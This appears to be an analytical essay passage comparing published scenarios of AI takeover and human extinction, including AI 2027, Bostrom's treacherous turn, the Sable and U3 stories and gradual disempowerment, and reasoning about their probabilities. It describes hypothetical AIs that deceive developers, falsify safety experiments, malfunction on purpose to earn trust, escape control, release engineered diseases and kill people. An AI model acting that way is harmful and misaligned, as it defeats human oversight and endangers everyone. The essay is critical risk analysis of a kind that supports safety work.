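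Even without the human-like creatures, Consensus-1 would want the land and would kill the people living on it. The attack doesn't depend on the brain scans either, because robots make them only after it has succeeded. If training had distorted Agent-4's goals differently, so that it wanted approval from the actual people who trained it and wouldn't accept a substitute, it would have had a reason to keep them alive, though it might still have altered their minds.

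## Other published routes to extinction and the steps they leave out

We can test whether a step in AI 2027 is necessary by removing it and asking whether people would still die, but the answer depends on whether we can think of a substitute. Other writers have already thought of many. A step is replaceable if a believable story reaches a similar end without it. If every story includes the step, it is probably necessary, though the writers may have borrowed it from each other.

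### A covert plan and an open strike

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a takeover in four phases. Researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. It becomes better than they are at improving it, and its abilities grow explosively. It then prepares in secret, pretending to be cooperative and escaping from human control if it has to. Once it is strong enough, it acts openly. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, it might start this last phase by killing humans to remove opposition. Bostrom also considers an AI so sure of its strength that it doesn't target anyone, but people die because its construction projects destroy their habitat.

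The AI in Bostrom's scenario needs hardly any of the politics in AI 2027. He thinks one human accomplice would probably be enough for the secret phase, because a superintelligence's power "resides in its brain, not its hands". After that phase, the AI builds its own machines.

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a book excerpt, explains why nobody stops the AI. It behaves better as it gets smarter while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn". By then people have watched self-driving cars and military robots get safer as they got smarter, and have seen earlier warnings prove wrong. Large industries depend on AI, and the new system has passed every test. The public in AI 2027 trusts Consensus-1 for much the same reasons.

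In one variation, which resembles Agent-4's plan, an AI that expects its makers to replace it might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way. The engineers would study the failure, think they had learned something, and put more trust in the next system, which might have similar goals. Agent-4 has an easier task because OpenBrain asks it to design the next system.

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that much more intelligence would bring much more power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size made humans dominant, but Davis replies that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. He asks whether a superintelligence might compare to humans as an elephant compares to a mouse, rather than as a human does.

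Davis's objection is more serious for Bostrom's story than for AI 2027. Bostrom's AI has to get its power almost entirely from being clever, while Agent-5 gets much of its power from governments that give it factories and weapons. The extra steps in AI 2027 add places where the story could fail, but they also make its ending easier to believe for someone who agrees with Davis.

### Sable and U3

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) presents this as the book's one "easy call". Yudkowsky and Soares also include a story, which they offer as only one of many ways things could go.

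In the story, a company called Galvanic trains an advanced reasoning model named Sable and sets it to work on a large collection of maths problems. Like Agent-4, Sable reasons in numbers instead of English, so nobody notices what it is planning. It escapes the company's control, acquires money and human helpers, and secretly causes a pandemic that comes in several waves. The survivors depend on AI for treatments and on robots to replace lost workers. Sable uses its growing resources to become far more intelligent and eventually has technology that works without people. Humanity dies as Sable puts the planet to other uses.

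AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how a video team adapted this plot. The team simplified or cut several plot points to fit the story into 40 minutes. It changed others to make Sable more like existing AI, because the book gives Sable some abilities that the most powerful models lacked. The story's argument probably doesn't depend on these details, since the adapted version still makes it.

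Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tells a faster and more violent story in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025). He calls it his "worst nightmare", not a prediction. An AI called U3 secretly takes over its developer's datacentres and falsifies the results of safety experiments. It lets foreign spies steal copies of it and earns money online. A rival AI accuses U3 of being misaligned, but officials ignore the warning because companies that are behind have an incentive to call the leader reckless.

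In Clymer's story, the AI U3 can't wait for governments to put it in charge of their armies because its rivals are getting stronger. It tricks the United States and China into a war with each other, then releases several engineered diseases. People it has protected from the diseases work in its hidden factories. Only about 3% of humanity survives, and by 2031 robots outnumber human workers. U3 could then kill the survivors, but it still has "a grain of morality" and keeps them comfortable under glass domes. The story ends in a takeover without extinction only because the AI cares slightly about people.

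U3 also attacks before it has enough robots to replace human workers, and uses survivors as labour until it does. In AI 2027, the robots are ready before the attack. A commenter objects that the surviving 3% of the population couldn't maintain all the industry U3 needs, which would soon stop working. Three per cent is about 240 million people, but most of them are scattered and starving, and very few would know how to make advanced chips. U3 would have to rely for several years on the chips and equipment it had stored. This makes its plan much riskier than Agent-5's, though an AI that expected to lose to a rival might take the risk.

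### Losing power without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control even if no AI ever planned a betrayal. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions depend on people. Wages make up about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70% of demand. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders.

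If AI does most of the work, less money goes to workers and their choices matter less to companies. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue. AI-run police and armies would also remove the chance that officers refuse an order. Companies and governments that kept humans in charge would lose out to those that didn't.

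Fixing one part of the problem can make another part worse. A generous basic income would protect people's spending power, but it would make them more dependent on the state just as they were losing influence over it, because the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Most people in AI 2027 are in this position in 2029, although an AI has arranged it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. AI businesses could outbid them for land and energy, or the economy could stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive. The paper concludes only that this could plausibly lead to extinction.

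The argument that people would lose influence is stronger than the argument that they would all die. A government with even a little concern for its citizens could feed them at a small and falling share of its income. For everyone to die, every government would have to stop caring, or lose the power to act, and stay that way while people starved. This could happen over decades, but the paper doesn't show that it is likely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose power. A long pause in AI progress would give institutions time to adapt.

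### The accounts compared

The table lists six steps from the race ending and whether each of the other stories includes them.

| Account | Trusted officials | Arms race | Robot economy | Deal between AIs | Intent to kill | Biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's race ending | Yes | Yes | Yes, before the attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bostrom's covert plan | No, one accomplice may do | No | Machines of some kind, after the secret phase | No | Perhaps | Not required |
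| Sable | No, though people rely on AI during the pandemic | No | Yes, after the pandemic begins | No | Not needed for the final deaths | Yes, but it doesn't kill everyone |
| U3 | No, though they ignore warnings | Yes | Yes, after most of the deaths | No | Yes, but it spares the survivors | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | Officials rely on AI, which needn't deceive them | One pressure among several | Yes, built up gradually | No | No | No |

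None of the other accounts has anything like Consensus-1. U3 attacks its rivals where it can and leaves them alone where they are too strong. Three accounts also leave out officials' trust, although in each of them the company that builds the AI has to trust it first. The arms race and the biological weapon are each missing from at least two accounts.

The robot economy is the only column where every account's entry is close to "yes". The order of events varies, and Bostrom's AI might use something very different from robots, but each story that ends with everyone dead needs a way to keep the AIs running without human labour. The accounts also share some conditions that aren't in the table. In all of them, people fail to intervene while they still can. In all but the U3 story, the only one with survivors, whatever ends up in control doesn't care enough about keeping people alive.

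The five accounts are not all independent of one another. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo and Larsen for conversations that inspired his story, and Larsen used to work at MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation. Bostrom thanks and quotes Yudkowsky in his book. The writers may all include a step because they have read the same essays. Kulveit and colleagues provide a better check because they reject the planned betrayal that the others share.

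This is less of a problem when a story leaves a step out. One believable account without an arms race is enough to show that the outcome doesn't require one, even if its author is a close friend of Kokotajlo's. But the account has to be believable, so someone who thinks Bostrom's single accomplice is absurd can't use his story to show that officials' trust is unnecessary.

### Why detail makes a story less likely

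An event plus an explanation can never be more likely than the event alone, because the event could also happen for some other reason. But people often judge the combination to be more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. The typical estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, and their typical estimate was 0.47%. Adding the invasion made a break easier to imagine, which made the combination seem more likely.

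The race ending could mislead readers in the same way. The table lists six steps, and the existence of a misaligned superintelligence makes seven. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all seven is about 21%, compared with about 41% if only four are needed. These numbers, like those below, are illustrative and not estimates of the real risk.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also make a story seem too unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver described six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination. With even odds at each, Trump's chance would have been about 2%. He won the nomination, and whatever got him over the early hurdles also helped him with the later ones.

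The steps in AI 2027 are connected in a similar way. Suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligence turns out to be extremely capable, in which case each of the seven steps has a 98% chance. Otherwise, each has a 62% chance. The average for each step is still 80%, but the chance of all seven is now

0.5 × 0.98^7 + 0.5 × 0.62^7 ≈ 45%

That is more than twice the 21% from multiplying the averages. Someone who saw the first three steps happen should therefore become more confident about the other four. Connections between the steps can also lower the odds, because a very intense arms race makes it easier to get weapons built but also raises the risk of a war that destroys the AIs' datacentres.

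### Adding up the alternatives

If a replaceable step fails, the AI can try a substitute. If the biological weapon works 80% of the time and drones would work in half of the remaining cases, the AI has a 90% chance of finding a weapon that works.

Whole routes to extinction can also substitute for each other. If there were three independent routes, each with a 21% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.79^3, or about 51%. A critic who correctly judged each route unlikely could therefore still underestimate the overall danger.

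But the routes aren't independent, because most of them start with the same kind of AI. Suppose the chance that someone builds a misaligned superintelligence is 40%, and that each of three routes would then succeed half the time. Each route has a 20% chance overall. Treating them as independent gives 49%, which can't be right, because it is higher than the chance that the AI exists at all. The correct figure is

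0.4 × (1 − 0.5^3) = 35%

Adding more routes could bring the total closer to 40% but never above it, so a tenth route involving a treacherous AI adds very little.

Gradual disempowerment adds more to the chance of extinction because, as Kulveit and colleagues stress, it could happen even if companies aligned each AI with its designers' intentions. If this route had a 10% chance of causing extinction in the 60% of cases without a misaligned superintelligence, the total would rise from 35% to 41%.

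*We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington), by a team from AI Safety Camp 2026, presents a tree of ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Users set their own probability for each branch and can see which of their assumptions affect the result most. This is more useful than arguing over one total probability, because two people with the same total may disagree about almost every branch.

### What the authors think the chances are

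AI researchers call their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe their "p(doom)". The term spread far beyond the field in September 2026, after a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the online panic when millions of people learned that leading researchers put the odds at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. As Axios points out, there is no scientific way to determine these odds, so they are best read as summaries of personal judgement.

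Kokotajlo and Alexander both worked on AI 2027, but before it was published they had given very different estimates of how likely a bad outcome was. Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that he thought there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. Alexander gave a figure of about 33% in March 2023. In 2026 Kokotajlo still thought that, under current conditions, AIs were more likely than not to turn on people.

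These figures cover every kind of AI catastrophe, including ones without special economic zones, a treaty or a biological weapon, so none of them is the probability of the race ending. Kokotajlo's 70% also includes outcomes in which people survive. If all of it referred to AI takeovers, and Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover were right, the chance of extinction would be about 18%. Someone who expected every takeover to kill everyone would put that chance at 70%. The chance that events follow AI 2027 closely is much lower on either view.

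### Critics who expect slower change

All these calculations assume that superintelligence could soon overpower human institutions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without becoming independent actors. After a technology is invented, people still have to build products with it and reorganise their work around them. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor write, "AI diffusion lags decades behind innovation".

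They also doubt that AI will far surpass people at everything, and predicted that it wouldn't do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has since beaten elite debaters at changing opinions, but most of those experiments required people to give up very little, so they don't settle the question. The prediction could be correct and still not protect anyone in the race ending, because a senator who takes Agent-5's advice thinks it serves her interests.

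In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) put more emphasis than before on how much AI could change society. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think people and organisations will change more slowly, which will limit the pace of AI's effects. They criticise AI company leaders for assuming that superintelligence will overcome these limits, and say that some of the industry's strongest critics make the same assumption. They want society to prepare several kinds of defence, and consider resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected.

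Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine, where AI may discover drugs much faster but clinical trials still take years. They ask how to make drug testing faster and more efficient. This is a problem for anyone who relies on slow institutions for safety, because reforms that help society benefit from AI sooner could also help an AI like Agent-5 get its factories approved sooner, unless the reforms also make it easier to detect and stop such an AI.

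Slow adoption is a serious problem for the race ending as written, where governments rearm and build a robot economy within about two years. It is a smaller problem for Bostrom's AI or Sable, because much of their work is secret and doesn't wait for anyone to adopt them. In Clymer's story, slow governments are one reason that U3 turns to violence. U3 still faces other delays, mainly from laboratory experiments that take days however fast it thinks. An AI that attacked early because officials were slow would also have fewer robots and a greater chance of losing.

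Gradual disempowerment could still happen if AI were adopted slowly. If replacing most human workers took 50 years instead of five, companies would still want to replace them. The extra time would help only if people used it to keep some control over their governments and economies.

All the routes with a treacherous AI would be less plausible if the critics showed that no AI will soon be capable enough to carry them out. AI has improved rapidly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. METR's November estimate that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research is evidence against their view, but a company can make faster progress while humans still choose most of the questions. Governing a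 country and planning a war are also open-ended, so if AI stays much worse at such tasks, Agent-5 could lose to people even if it were the best programmer in the world.
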